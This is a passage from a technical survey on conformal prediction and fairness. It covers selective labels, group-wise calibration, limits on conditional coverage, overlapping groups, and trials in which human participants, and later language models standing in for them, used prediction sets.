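A different problem arises when a model's user looks only at certain new cases. A bank might compute a 90% interval for every applicant but read only the ten that look most promising. Marginal coverage does not ensure that 90% of those ten intervals are right. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug-discovery dataset in which prediction sets were meant to be wrong 1% of the time. More than 30% of the sets that contained only "active" were wrong.

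One method calibrates the interval for each selected applicant on a smaller group of calibration cases. It puts each calibration case in the applicant's place, reruns the selection rule, and keeps the cases for which the rule gives the same selection result. It then sets the interval's width from the errors on those cases, which gives the interval its stated coverage among selected people. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses the same problem when cases arrive one at a time.

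This guarantee requires calibration cases that are exchangeable with the new ones before selection, and a selection rule that the developer can rerun. A bank can rerun its own ranking of applicants, but not a decision based on a loan officer's impression of an applicant five years ago.

### Why both repairs fail when judges knew more than the data

In the bail example, all the files in group B look the same and judges released half of the group, so every released defendant gets a weight of 2. Doubling every case leaves the recorded rate at 20%, and the prediction set is still "no misconduct".

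Calibrating only on people the new rule would select also fails. If the court's new rule is to release all of group B, every calibration case satisfies it, so the method keeps them all and the calibration set stays the same. That set still has no outcomes for detained defendants.

Nobody can tell from the records alone that there is a problem. The records would look the same if everyone in group B had a 20% risk and judges had released half of them at random, in which case the 20% rate would be right. Without further assumptions, the detained half could have any misconduct rate from 0% to 100%, so the whole group's rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

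### Intervals that allow for hidden selection

Some methods rely on assumptions about how hidden information affected selection. A developer can specify a formula for the selection process, as the economist James Heckman did in a 1979 model, or assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced it. In *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables*, Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) examine how much is possible without such assumptions.

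Suppose a lender approves 95% of applicants and wants a 90% interval for how much money each applicant would repay. The outcomes of rejected applicants might all fall outside the interval, so to guarantee 90% coverage of all applicants, it must contain 0.90/0.95, or about 95%, of the recorded outcomes. If the lender approves only 80%, even an interval that contains every recorded outcome is guaranteed to cover only 80% of applicants. Lee and colleagues prove that if the outcome can be any number, the recorded share is below the target, and nothing else is known, any method that guarantees the target coverage must produce infinitely wide intervals on average.

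An instrument can improve on this. It is a variable that affects whether an outcome gets recorded but, among people with the same file, is unrelated to the outcome itself. In a Zambian health survey, for example, the interviewer may influence whether a person agrees to an HIV test but not whether the person has HIV. Randomly assigned judges can also serve as an instrument.

What matters is a quantity they call the identification index. For each possible outcome, take the interviewer most likely to get it on record, then average those best chances over everyone's outcomes:

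Γ = E[max over z of P(D = 1 | Y, X, Z = z)]

Here Z is the interviewer, and Y is the person's outcome, whether or not anyone recorded it. Suppose half the people in a wage survey are low earners and half are high earners. One interviewer gets answers from 95% of low earners and 60% of high earners, and another gets the reverse. Each gets answers from only 77.5% of people overall, but the index is 95% because, for each earnings group, one of the interviewers gets answers from 95%. A finite 90% interval is therefore possible.

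Lee and colleagues tested a practical version on wage data and self-reported heights, but not on loans or bail. Its coverage was generally close to or above the target. In New York, a single judge who releases 85% of defendants would guarantee an index of at least 85%, which is enough for an 80% target but not necessarily for a 90% one. Arnold and colleagues can conclude more because they assume that the trend across judges continues smoothly to a release rate of 100%, which researchers cannot fully test with the recorded outcomes.

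A lender can avoid that assumption by approving some applicants at random. If it would normally reject 1,000 people, it could lend to 50 of them chosen by lottery and give each a weight of 20. Because the lender knows the probability of winning, hidden information no longer matters and the weighted guarantee holds exactly. The lender has to accept the extra defaults, and with only 50 cases the interval will still vary a lot from one lottery to the next.

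## Can intervals be made equally reliable for every group?

A hospital's 90% intervals can be much more reliable for one group than for another, even when it has recorded outcomes for all its patients and its calibration cases therefore resemble the patients it will score next. In the earlier example of short medical histories, one pooled cut-off gave 99% coverage in group A and 81% in group B. The most direct remedy is equalized coverage, which means the same stated coverage in each protected group.

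### Calibrating each group separately

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed a small change to split conformal prediction:

1. Train one model on data from everyone.
2. Divide the calibration cases by group, and compute the model's error on each case.
3. In a group with n_g calibration cases, take the k-th smallest error as the cut-off, where k = ⌈(n_g + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
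4. Give each new person the model's forecast plus and minus the cut-off for that person's own group.

Suppose the hospital has nine calibration patients in each group and wants 80% coverage. The forecasts missed by 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 days in group A, and by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 days in group B.

| | Cut-off | Calibration patients inside, group A | Calibration patients inside, group B |
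|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 7 days | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Separate, group A | 3 days | 8 of 9 | – |
| Separate, group B | 8 days | – | 8 of 9 |

The pooled cut-off is the 16th smallest of all 18 errors. It is wider than group A needs and too narrow for group B.

Romano and colleagues prove that, if the cases are exchangeable and no two errors tie, coverage in every group g satisfies

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C | G = g) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n_g + 1)

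where C is the interval. The proof is the ranking argument for split conformal prediction, applied within one group at a time. With 99 calibration cases in a group and a 90% target, that group's coverage is between 90% and 91%.

In this basic version, everyone in a group gets an interval of the same width. In a refinement called conformalized quantile regression, the model estimates a lower and an upper end for each person. The error is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end, counted as negative if the outcome falls inside the range. The group's cut-off widens or narrows the range of everyone in the group by the same amount. Both versions require the hospital to know each new patient's group, which the law does not always let a decision-maker use.

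### A case study on the use of health care

Romano and colleagues tested the method on 15,656 people from the 2016 US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. The outcome was a count of doctor visits, hospital visits and similar services. They converted it to a logarithmic scale because a few people use far more care than most. They trained neural networks with a 90% target and averaged the results over 40 random splits of the data.

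| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Average length, non-white | Average length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, pooled | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Basic, by group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Quantile, pooled | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Quantile, by group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

Group-wise calibration closed the coverage gap, and it gave white people longer intervals because their use of care was harder to predict. For an interval of length 2.74 on the logarithmic scale, the upper end is about 15 times the lower end (after adding one to each score). For a length of 3.15, it is about 23 times.

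Switching to quantile regression cut the gap from 4.9 points to 1.1 without any group-wise step (third row), so group-wise calibration does not deserve all the credit. But that was a lucky result on one dataset, whereas the group-wise versions come with a guarantee. Romano and colleagues also tried training a separate model for each group, which made the intervals slightly longer than training one model on everyone.

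They acknowledge that some people would consider unequal interval lengths unfair in themselves. They reply that a long interval shows where the model has little information, and should prompt the developer to collect more data or better features. Decision-makers may not respond that way, and may instead treat people with long intervals worse.

The guarantee in this study covers the use of health care, which can differ from the need for it. Relative to white people, the basic model tended to forecast too much use for non-white people, 51% of whom used no more care than forecast, compared with 45% of white people. Calibrating by group corrects this, partly by lowering the upper ends of non-white people's intervals. If non-white people get less care than they need, as black patients did in the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the correction moves those upper ends further from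 need. The survey score cannot show how often this happens.

### The price of small groups

Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer cases to set each cut-off. At a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets an infinitely wide interval.

Even in larger groups, coverage depends on which calibration cases happen to be drawn. Under the Beta distribution described earlier, true coverage for a group with 50 cases has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points and falls below 85% for roughly one calibration set in nine. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point. A hospital with 1,000 calibration patients in group A and 50 in group B could therefore follow the method exactly and still have coverage that differs by several points between the groups.

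Combining attributes quickly makes groups small. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou and Sesia, 2024) used data on nursery-school applications with five potentially sensitive attributes, such as the parents' occupation and the family's finances. These attributes have 3, 4, 2, 3 and 3 possible values, which makes 216 combinations. The largest experiments had 2,500 calibration cases, an average of fewer than 12 per combination. Calibrating separately for every combination produced very large prediction sets unless the sample was very large.

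### Other meanings of equal treatment

Equalized coverage is one of several conditions researchers have proposed for an interval or set C. These conditions differ in whom they compare and what they require to be equal.

| Condition | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized coverage | P(Y ∈ C, given G = g) ≥ 1 − α for every group g | Reliable intervals for each group as a whole |
| Equal opportunity of coverage | P(Y ∈ C, given G = g and Y = y) is the same for every g, and P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α | Equal reliability for people with the same outcome |
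| Conformal Fairness, in one version | P(y ∈ C, given G = g) differs between groups by at most c, for each favourable answer y | Similar chances of having a favourable answer in the set |
| Counterfactual fairness | C(X, g) = C(X′, g′), where X′ is what the person's features would have been in group g′ | The same set for a person, whichever group they belong to |

In *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) calibrated salary forecasts separately for men and women. The intervals contained the actual salaries of 90% of each sex overall, but among the lowest-paid tenth of people, they contained those of about 65% of the men and 55% of the women.

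Their method divides recorded salaries into bands and finds a cut-off for each combination of sex and band. A new person's band is unknown, so the method computes an interval with each band's cut-off, keeps the part of each interval that lies inside its band, and joins these parts together. It also lets the coverage target vary between bands to shorten the intervals, while keeping the average target at 90%.

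This reduced the average gap between men and women in the same band from 5.0 to about 3 percentage points, with slightly shorter intervals. Another method, designed for 90% coverage in every band, needed intervals about $160,000 wide on average, compared with $92,000. The tradeoff was a small departure from equalized coverage, with 91.0% for men and 89.6% for women. The departure was larger on the medical survey, with 92.7% for white people and 88.5% for non-white people.

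A simple example shows why the two conditions conflict. Suppose intervals contain the salaries of 80% of low-paid people and 100% of high-paid people, regardless of sex. If half of men and 80% of women are low-paid, overall coverage is 90% for men and 84% for women. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the two conditions can never both hold when salaries differ between groups and coverage depends on salary. This is true when the outcome has only two values, but not in general. Suppose there is also a middle salary band with 90% coverage. If 25% of men are low-paid, 50% are in the middle band and 25% are high-paid, and the shares for women are 40%, 20% and 40%, coverage is 90% for both sexes. Such a balance would be a coincidence, so a developer usually has to choose between the two conditions.

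The condition also depends heavily on the records, because it uses them to decide who is comparable. If a hospital applied it to days of care, a healthy patient and a sick patient whom doctors sent home would count as having the same outcome.

*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a developer choose a fairness measure and the largest acceptable gap between groups, c. The method starts from the usual conformal cut-off and tries higher ones. For each, it uses the calibration data to estimate how often each group's sets would include a favourable answer, allowing for the group's size. It then keeps the lowest cut-off that meets the limit. Because everyone can share that cut-off, the developer needs group labels for calibration but not for each new person.

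Suppose a lender's prediction sets include "will repay" for 90% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B. Group B's rate is two thirds of group A's. Raising the cut-off adds answers to the sets, and the rates might become 95% and 76%. Group B's rate is then four fifths of group A's, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on selection rates in employment.

On census data with nine racial groups and four income bands, the framework raised the lowest such ratio from 0.36–0.40 to about 0.8. The average set grew from just over two income bands to about 2.7. This substantial loss of information comes from the way the method works. A high enough cut-off would achieve perfect equality by putting every answer in every set, but the sets would then be useless.

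**Counterfactually fair sets.** The last condition in the table is about a single person. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, start with a causal model of how group membership affects a person's other features. They use it to work out what those features would have been in each group. For every possible answer, they compute the error score for each version of the person and combine the scores, for example by averaging them. They then apply ordinary split conformal prediction to the combined scores.

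Suppose the answer "will repay" has an error score of 0.3 when an applicant is listed as a man and 0.5 when the same applicant is listed as a woman. With a cut-off of 0.45, ordinary conformal prediction would include the answer in the man's set but not the woman's. The averaged score is 0.4 for both versions, so both get the same set whatever the cut-off is after recalibration.

Guldogan and colleagues prove that the sets keep their marginal coverage and do not change with the person's group. The proof of the second property assumes that the causal model is right, that a person's background can be worked out exactly from their features and group, and that this background is unrelated to group membership. These assumptions are much stronger than exchangeability, and a lender has no obvious way to check them.

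### Why no method can promise coverage for each person

A patient would like to know that her own interval is 90% reliable, not just that intervals for women are reliable on average. Earlier researchers had proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible patient file without further assumptions, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why. If files contain continuous measurements, such as exact blood results, no two patients are likely to have the same file. Other patients' outcomes then help predict hers only if patients with similar files tend to have similar outcomes, which conformal prediction does not assume. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for almost every file, whatever the distribution of the data, must produce intervals of infinite average length for almost every such file.

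Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to coverage of 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One way to meet it is to ask for overall coverage of 1 − αδ. With a 90% target and subgroups of at least 10%, that means 99%. The intervals then miss only 1% of the population, and even if everyone they miss is in the same tenth, coverage in that tenth is still 90%. If forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 days, the interval widens from ±3.3 to ±5.2 days. To protect subgroups as small as 1%, the hospital would have to ask for 99.9%, which means ±6.6 days and at least 999 calibration cases.

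Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better than this crude approach. The way around the result is to protect a limited collection of groups, which someone has to name in advance or find in the data.

### Groups that overlap

Equalized coverage works as described when each person belongs to exactly one group. A woman over 65 belongs to at least two, which may have different cut-offs. The hospital could give her the wider interval, but if it did this for everyone, most groups would get more coverage than they need.

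Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, calibrates scores across overlapping groups. The developer finds a group and a band of scores where the average score differs from the recorded outcome rate, shifts those people's scores to close the gap, and repeats until no large gap remains. Each shift lowers the squared error by the share of people affected times the square of the gap, so the process must end.

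In the earlier example of 40 people who all scored 50%, each combination of race and sex had a reoffending rate of 30% or 70%. If the developer includes the four combinations among the groups, each shift corrects the scores of a quarter of the people by 20 points. This lowers the squared error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, so four shifts lower it from 0.25 to 0.21. If the developer includes only the two races and the two sexes, no scores are shifted, because each of those groups has an overall reoffending rate of 50%.

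In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues do something similar for prediction sets when people arrive one at a time. Their algorithm, MVP, keeps a running count of how far coverage has been above or below the target for each group and each range of cut-offs. When a woman over 65 arrives, the algorithm combines the counts for all her groups. It looks for two neighbouring ranges of cut-offs, one with too much coverage so far and one with too little, and randomly picks a cut-off where they meet. Once the outcome is known, it updates the counts.

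Coverage then approaches the target in every named group and among people within each group who received similar cut-offs. The second requirement rules out a method that lists every answer for 90% of people and none for the other 10%, which would achieve 90% coverage but give no information. Bastani and colleagues' guarantee does not require exchangeability. It holds even if an opponent chooses each person and outcome to make the method fail, under the mild condition that error scores do not pile up on single values. For a group and range of cut-offs that has come up n times, the gap between actual and target coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

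The algorithm does need to see every outcome. A lender that never observes what rejected applicants would have repaid could not update the counts for them. Selective labels therefore remain a problem, even for a method that tolerates almost any other change in the data.

A method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) keeps the exchangeability assumption and guarantees at least the stated coverage for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. The cut-off is the sum of the amounts for the groups a person belongs to. For example, it might be 3 days for everyone, plus 1 day for women and 2 days for people over 65, so a woman over 65 gets an interval of ±6 days. The method chooses these amounts by quantile regression on the calibration errors, and it includes the new person in the regression by trying possible values for her error. For the nursery-school attributes, it would have to estimate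 11 amounts instead of 216 cut-offs. However, the guarantee covers each value of each attribute, but covers a combination of values only if the developer adds it to the list.

### Finding the groups that need protection

Another approach is to look for the groups with poor coverage and spend the calibration data on them. Zhou and Sesia select at most one attribute for each new person, in the basic version of their method:

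1. For each calibration case, build a prediction set from all the other cases, and note whether it misses the recorded answer.
2. For each attribute, find the group with the highest share of misses.
3. If the worst share is significantly above the allowed 10%, select that attribute. Otherwise select none.
4. Calibrate a set on the people who share the new person's value of the selected attribute, and combine it with the ordinary set.

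Choosing a group after looking at the calibration errors would normally break exchangeability, because the new person's error isn't used in the choice. Zhou and Sesia therefore add the new person to the calibration data, try each possible answer for that person, and combine the resulting sets. They prove that the combined set has at least 90% coverage in the group defined by the selected attribute.

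In simulated medical data with six possible diagnoses, the diagnosis was harder to predict for a "blue" group that made up 10% of patients. Ordinary prediction sets had low coverage in that group, and calibrating separately for every combination of attributes gave sets too large to be informative. The new method brought coverage in the blue group close to the target with sets that were, on average, not much larger than the ordinary ones. Its main weakness is that it often failed to select any attribute when the total sample was 200, and small samples are where a minority most needs protection.

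Searching one attribute at a time cannot find a problem that affects white women and black men but not white men or black women. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to look for such groups. The network compresses each person's features into a few numbers and estimates the probability that the person belongs to a badly covered group. The researchers train it to select the group with the lowest possible coverage, subject to a minimum group size. They then draw several groups from these probabilities, calibrate a prediction set on each, and combine these sets with the ordinary one.

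In their simulated data, the difficult cases were red women and blue men. Of the methods tested, only theirs reached 90% coverage in that group at every sample size. When the researchers let Zhou and Sesia's method select two attributes, it also reached 90% with samples of 500 or more, but its prediction sets were considerably larger.

The results of a more flexible search are harder to interpret. In another simulation by Xu and colleagues, a search through groups with straight boundaries found one with 75% coverage that contained at least a fifth of the people. A search that also allowed curved boundaries found one with 67% coverage. Some of that shortfall is probably luck, since the worst of 1,000 candidate groups will appear to have low coverage even if true coverage is 90% in all of them. A learned group also has no obvious name, so a hospital may struggle to explain whom the hospital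 is protecting, although Xu and colleagues can often identify the features that matter most.

### Gaps hidden inside equal averages

Equal coverage for men and women can also hide gaps within occupations. Suppose a model predicts people's occupations from their biographies, and the data contain 50 nurses and 50 surgeons of each sex.

| Prediction set contains the recorded occupation | Women | Men |
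|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 48 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Surgeons | 42 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Total | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Calibrating separately for all four combinations would solve this but bring back the problem of small groups. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative called Tilted Mondrian ("Mondrian" is the usual name for calibrating each group separately). They measure coverage for each combination on a separate part of the data. They then raise the error scores of the sex with higher coverage in an occupation, which makes its sets less likely to include that occupation, and lower the scores of the other sex. They accept an adjustment only if it widens no gap, does not reduce coverage for any disadvantaged combination, and reduces it for an advantaged one by at most one percentage point. Finally, they keep these adjustments fixed and calibrate men and women separately on fresh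 data, which preserves the 90% guarantee for each sex.

Coverage for women is an average over occupations, so a gain for women surgeons has to come from women in other occupations. Gao and colleagues use this to derive a limit for any method that obeys the same rules. Suppose surgeons are 10% of the women in the data, and women have the higher coverage in occupations that account for another 40%. If women's coverage falls by one point in each of those occupations, coverage for women surgeons can rise by at most 40/10 = 4 points. Coverage for men surgeons can fall by one point, so the gap among surgeons can shrink by at most 5 points.

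| Prediction task | Worst gap before | Worst gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from biographies | 16.1 points | 9.0 points |
| Occupation from census data | 3.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Income from census data | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Activity from a time-use survey | 1.0 point | 1.3 points |

The first row compares men and women in the same occupation, and the largest improvement was among surgeons. The average set barely grew in any of the four tasks. The last task had almost no gap to begin with, and the adjustment made its worst gap slightly larger on the test data. These results suggest the method is worth trying when gaps are large, but even its best result left a gap of 9 points.

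### Equal coverage of records and unequal coverage of need

All the coverage guarantees in this section are for recorded outcomes. In the earlier hospital examples, 90% intervals contained patients' actual need 98% of the time when a group's records had random errors, but only 56% of the time when the records were always 3 days too low. Those intervals satisfy equalized coverage exactly, because they contain the recorded outcome 90% of the time in every group. A search for badly covered groups would therefore select none, and neither MVP nor Tilted Mondrian would have a shortfall to correct.

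The nursery-school experiments also involve errors in the records. Zhou and Sesia, like Xu and colleagues, randomly altered the recorded outcomes of some applicants to create a group that was hard to predict. They counted a prediction set as correct if it contained the altered outcome. This reasonably tests whether a method can find a hard group, but it does not measure how often the sets contained the original outcome.

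Two of the fairness conditions, counterfactual fairness and the version of Conformal Fairness that compares how often sets include a favourable answer, do not involve the outcome, so they can change intervals that a coverage check would leave unchanged. In the example where the records are always 3 days too low for group B, averaging the error scores a patient would have as a member of each group would have the same effect as withholding group membership from the model, which raised coverage of need in group B from 56% to 90%. This happens because the error is constant and the forecasts are otherwise right. The method still guarantees coverage only for recorded days.

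## Do equally reliable intervals lead to fairer decisions?

Hospitals, lenders and employers usually pass a prediction set to a person, who then chooses one diagnosis, loan decision or candidate. Sets with the same coverage in every group may help that person more with one group than with another if their sizes differ, since a doctor learns more from a list of two possible diagnoses than from a list of five.

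### A trial with 600 participants

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in three randomised trials, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. ("Disparate impact" here means a gap in accuracy gains, not the legal concept.) They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans and recruited 600 paid participants online, 200 for each task.

In one task, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. In another, they read a short biography of a man or woman and chose from 10 occupations. In the third, they listened to an actor speak a short phrase and chose from eight emotions. The researchers compared results by the age of the people in the photographs, and by sex in the other two tasks.

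For each task, 50 participants worked unaided. The other 150 also saw a list of likely answers from a model, in one of three versions:

- Pooled lists used a single conformal cut-off for everyone.
- Group-wise lists used a separate cut-off for each group, to equalize coverage.
- Average-k lists, which are not conformal, included every answer whose probability exceeded a cut-off chosen to give the lists a certain average length.

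All three versions were designed to include the correct answer 90% of the time, and participants knew this. After 20 practice rounds, each participant answered 50 questions, for a total of 30,000 responses.

The researchers measured the benefit of a list by how much it multiplied the odds of a correct answer, after adjusting for the difficulty of the question and for repeated answers from the same participant. Group-wise lists had an estimated benefit of 1.37 for photographs of younger people and 0.91 for photographs of older people, so the largest ratio of benefits between age groups was about 1.5. If unaided participants are right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), a benefit of 1.37 raises this to 67% and a benefit of 0.91 lowers it to 58%.

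| Task | Lists | Coverage gap | Gap in average list length | Largest ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 answers | 1.11 |
| Photographs | Pooled | 11.4 points | 0.75 answers | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Group-wise | 2.6 points | 3.16 answers | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 answers | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Pooled | 2.7 points | 0.03 answers | 1.12 |
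| Biographies | Group-wise | 0.0 points | 0.43 answers | 1.33 |
| Speech | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 answers | 1.02 |
| Speech | Pooled | 3.9 points | 0.07 answers | 1.01 |
| Speech | Group-wise | 0.6 points | 0.71 answers | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, group-wise calibration narrowed the coverage gap but widened the gap in list length and made the benefits more unequal. For the photographs, the difference in accuracy gains between the age groups that benefited most and least was 3.2 percentage points with pooled lists and 6.3 with group-wise lists.

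Cresswell and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for equalized set size, meaning the same average list length in every group, instead of equalized coverage. They also suggest equalizing how often each group gets a list with only one answer.

The evidence that group-wise lists are a problem is stronger than the evidence that this remedy works. On biographies, average-k lists were almost exactly as long for women as for men, yet their ratio of benefits was 1.34, about the same as for group-wise lists. They should have done best if list length were all that mattered. On photographs, average-k lists had a larger gap in length than pooled lists but a smaller ratio of benefits.

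The ratios are also imprecise. The largest ratio between groups can never be below 1, so random variation pushes it up even when a list helps everyone equally. The researchers report it as a descriptive statistic, without a significance test. Several of the underlying effects were not significant at the 5% level, including the apparent harm to older people and the benefit of group-wise lists for men's speech. The two conformal methods ranked in the same order in all three tasks, but if either order were equally likely in each task, group-wise lists would do worse all three times in one case out of eight.

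The participants were not doctors or judges, and their answers counted as correct if they matched the dataset's labels. Scoring answers this way matters where records are biased, because people tend to follow the lists. With pooled lists, participants picked a listed answer 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and group. If a hospital's lists reflected biased records, doctors who followed them would agree with the records more often but might serve patients worse.

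### Why a longer list can help less

Suppose a model ranks possible diagnoses for patients in two equally large groups, and its ranking is less accurate for group B.

| Correct diagnosis is among the model's | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 90% | 75% |
| Top 3 | 95% | 85% |
| Top 4 | 98% | 90% |

With one pooled cut-off and a 90% target, every patient gets a list of three, because lists of that length cover 95% of group A and 85% of group B, which averages to 90%. To cover 90% of each group, the hospital would have to give group A lists of two and group B lists of four.

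Now suppose doctors choose only from the list. If the correct diagnosis is on it, they pick it 90% of the time from a list of two, 80% from a list of three and 70% from a list of four. With pooled lists they are right for 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of group A and 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% of group B.

| Share of patients diagnosed correctly | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Without lists | 66% | 58% |
| Pooled lists | 76% | 68% |
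| Lists with equalized coverage | 81% | 63% |

The pooled lists raise accuracy by 10 points in both groups. Equalizing coverage raises the gain to 15 points for group A but cuts it to 5 for group B, whose model is less accurate.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the biography task with their own lists, the lists changed in much the same way. Pooled lists covered men less well than women. Group-wise calibration raised men's coverage by about two points, but their average list grew from 1.70 answers to about 2.03, while women's shrank from 1.65 to 1.56. In the original trial, group-wise lists helped more than pooled lists with biographies of women and less with biographies of men.

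The result depends on how quickly lists become less useful as they get longer. In the diagnosis example, group B would do better with lists of four diagnoses than with lists of three if doctors picked the correct diagnosis from a list of four at least 76% of the time, instead of 70%. A doctor who can run a test for every diagnosis on the list may come close to 100% however long it is. For that doctor, a missing diagnosis is worse than an extra one, so equalized coverage is the better choice for group B. Participants who had one second to look at a photograph, by contrast, had no way to check the answers on their lists.

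### Equal coverage or equal length

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, explain mathematically why a developer usually cannot equalize both. They begin with what a pooled cut-off does to coverage. Let p_g be the share of people in group g, and let F_g(q) be the group's coverage when everyone has the cut-off q. With plenty of calibration data and no ties, the developer chooses q so that average coverage is on target:

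Σ p_g × F_g(q) = 1 − α

The shares add up to 1, so subtracting 1 − α from both sides gives

Σ p_g × [F_g(q) − (1 − α)] = 0

Each bracket is the difference between a group's coverage and the target. Weighted by group size, these differences sum to zero. In the diagnosis example they are +5 and −5 points. If group B were a tenth of the patients, an excess of 1 point for group A would mean a shortfall of 9 points for group B.

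Separate cut-offs remove these errors, but they change the lengths of the lists. Gao and colleagues prove that equalized coverage forces unequal average lengths if the groups that need higher cut-offs already have longer lists at a shared cut-off. They also prove a result in the other direction. Let λ_A and λ_B be the average lengths that give groups A and B exactly the target coverage, and suppose the developer gives both groups an average length λ between the two. If each extra answer adds at least κ_A to group A's coverage and κ_B to group B's over the relevant range, then

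coverage gap ≥ κ_A × (λ − λ_A) + κ_B × (λ_B − λ)

In the diagnosis example, λ_A is 2, λ_B is 4 and λ is 3, and one extra answer adds 5 points in each group. The formula gives a gap of at least 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10 points, which equals the actual difference between 95% and 85%. Both gaps can vanish only if the groups need the same average length to reach the target, so the theorem, like the impossibility results for scores, matters when groups differ.

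How much it matters varies widely. The researchers applied the theory to a larger set of photographs from the same source as the trial's, using the same type of image model.

| Age group | Share of photographs | Coverage error with pooled lists | Average length with equalized coverage | Change in coverage if all groups then average 2.17 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 18% | +1.8 points | 1.88 answers | +0.5 points |
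| Middle | 57% | −0.4 points | 2.09 answers | +0.3 points |
| Older | 5% | −1.1 points | 1.99 answers | +2.6 points |
| Unknown | 20% | −0.2 points | 2.71 answers | −4.2 points |

The pooled coverage gap here is less than 3 points, compared with 11.4 in the trial. Different settings and chance may each explain some of the difference. When Liu and colleagues repeated the photograph task, only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed older people. With so few cases, measured coverage typically varies by about 3 points from sample to sample.

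The conflict between equal coverage and equal list length nearly disappeared on a set of biographies. Gao and colleagues used a classifier that needed barely more than one answer per list to reach 90% coverage. Switching from pooled to group-wise cut-offs typically changed the average length by about 0.005 answers, and equalizing length typically changed coverage by less than 0.2 percentage points. A developer with a good enough model may therefore have little need to choose between the two.

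### Language models as stand-ins for people

Trials with people are expensive, so Liu and colleagues replaced the participants with language models. They gave each model the photograph, biography or recording with a list of likely answers, and required it to choose one answer. For biographies, 60,000 choices from GPT-4o-mini cost less than a dollar. Cresswell and colleagues had paid their participants about £1,500.

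To validate the approach, the researchers checked whether language models would also show more unequal benefits with group-wise lists. The table gives the largest ratio of benefits as a percentage above 1, so 1.26 becomes 26%.

| Task | People, pooled | People, group-wise | Language models, pooled | Language models, group-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
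| Speech | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

The order matches the human results in every task, although the sizes differ considerably. On biographies, the match depends on a statistical adjustment for how often the language model chose an answer from the list. Without the adjustment, the figures were 27% for pooled lists and 10% for group-wise lists, the opposite of the order for people. The researchers sensibly adjust because language models follow the lists more closely than people do. But they also justify the adjustment by its agreement with the human results, so that agreement is weak evidence that the method works. With the adjustment, a second language model, Llama-3.2-3B, also produced the human order on biographies, at 50% for pooled lists and 66% for group-wise lists.

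The cheaper method let Liu and colleagues add a fourth task, predicting a person's income bracket from census data, and more ways of making lists. One of these, label-clustered calibration, sorts the possible answers into clusters by how hard they are to predict and sets a cut-off for each cluster. If "dentist" is easy to recognise and "professor" is hard, they can have different cut-offs, but each cut-off is the same for men and women.

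The researchers prove that the gap in average list length between two groups is at most the sum of three terms:

1. how much list length varies between answers in the same cluster;
2. how much it varies between clusters;
3. how much it differs between the two groups among people with the same correct answer, weighted by how common each answer is.

Putting every answer in one cluster, which is the same as pooling, removes the second term but can make the first large. Giving every answer its own cluster does the reverse and leaves few calibration cases for rare answers. For both biographies and speech, two clusters gave the smallest gap in length. The theorem limits how large the gap can be but does not guarantee that clustering will reduce it.

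The benefits were more mixed. The table again shows the largest ratio of benefits as a percentage above 1. "Backward" calibration starts by limiting the length of each list and lets the coverage level vary.

| Task | Pooled | Group-wise | Label-clustered | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9.0% | 37.7% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Biographies | 6.9% | 8.1% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Speech | 10.5% | 79.2% | 12.1% | 17.0% |
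| Income | 19.4% | 17.5% | 7.2% | 19.7% |

Label clustering beat pooling on biographies and income but not on photographs or speech. Backward calibration had the most equal benefits on biographies, largely because it helped so little. The language model was right 79.0% of the time without lists, 79.4% with lists from backward calibration and 80.7% with lists from pooling.

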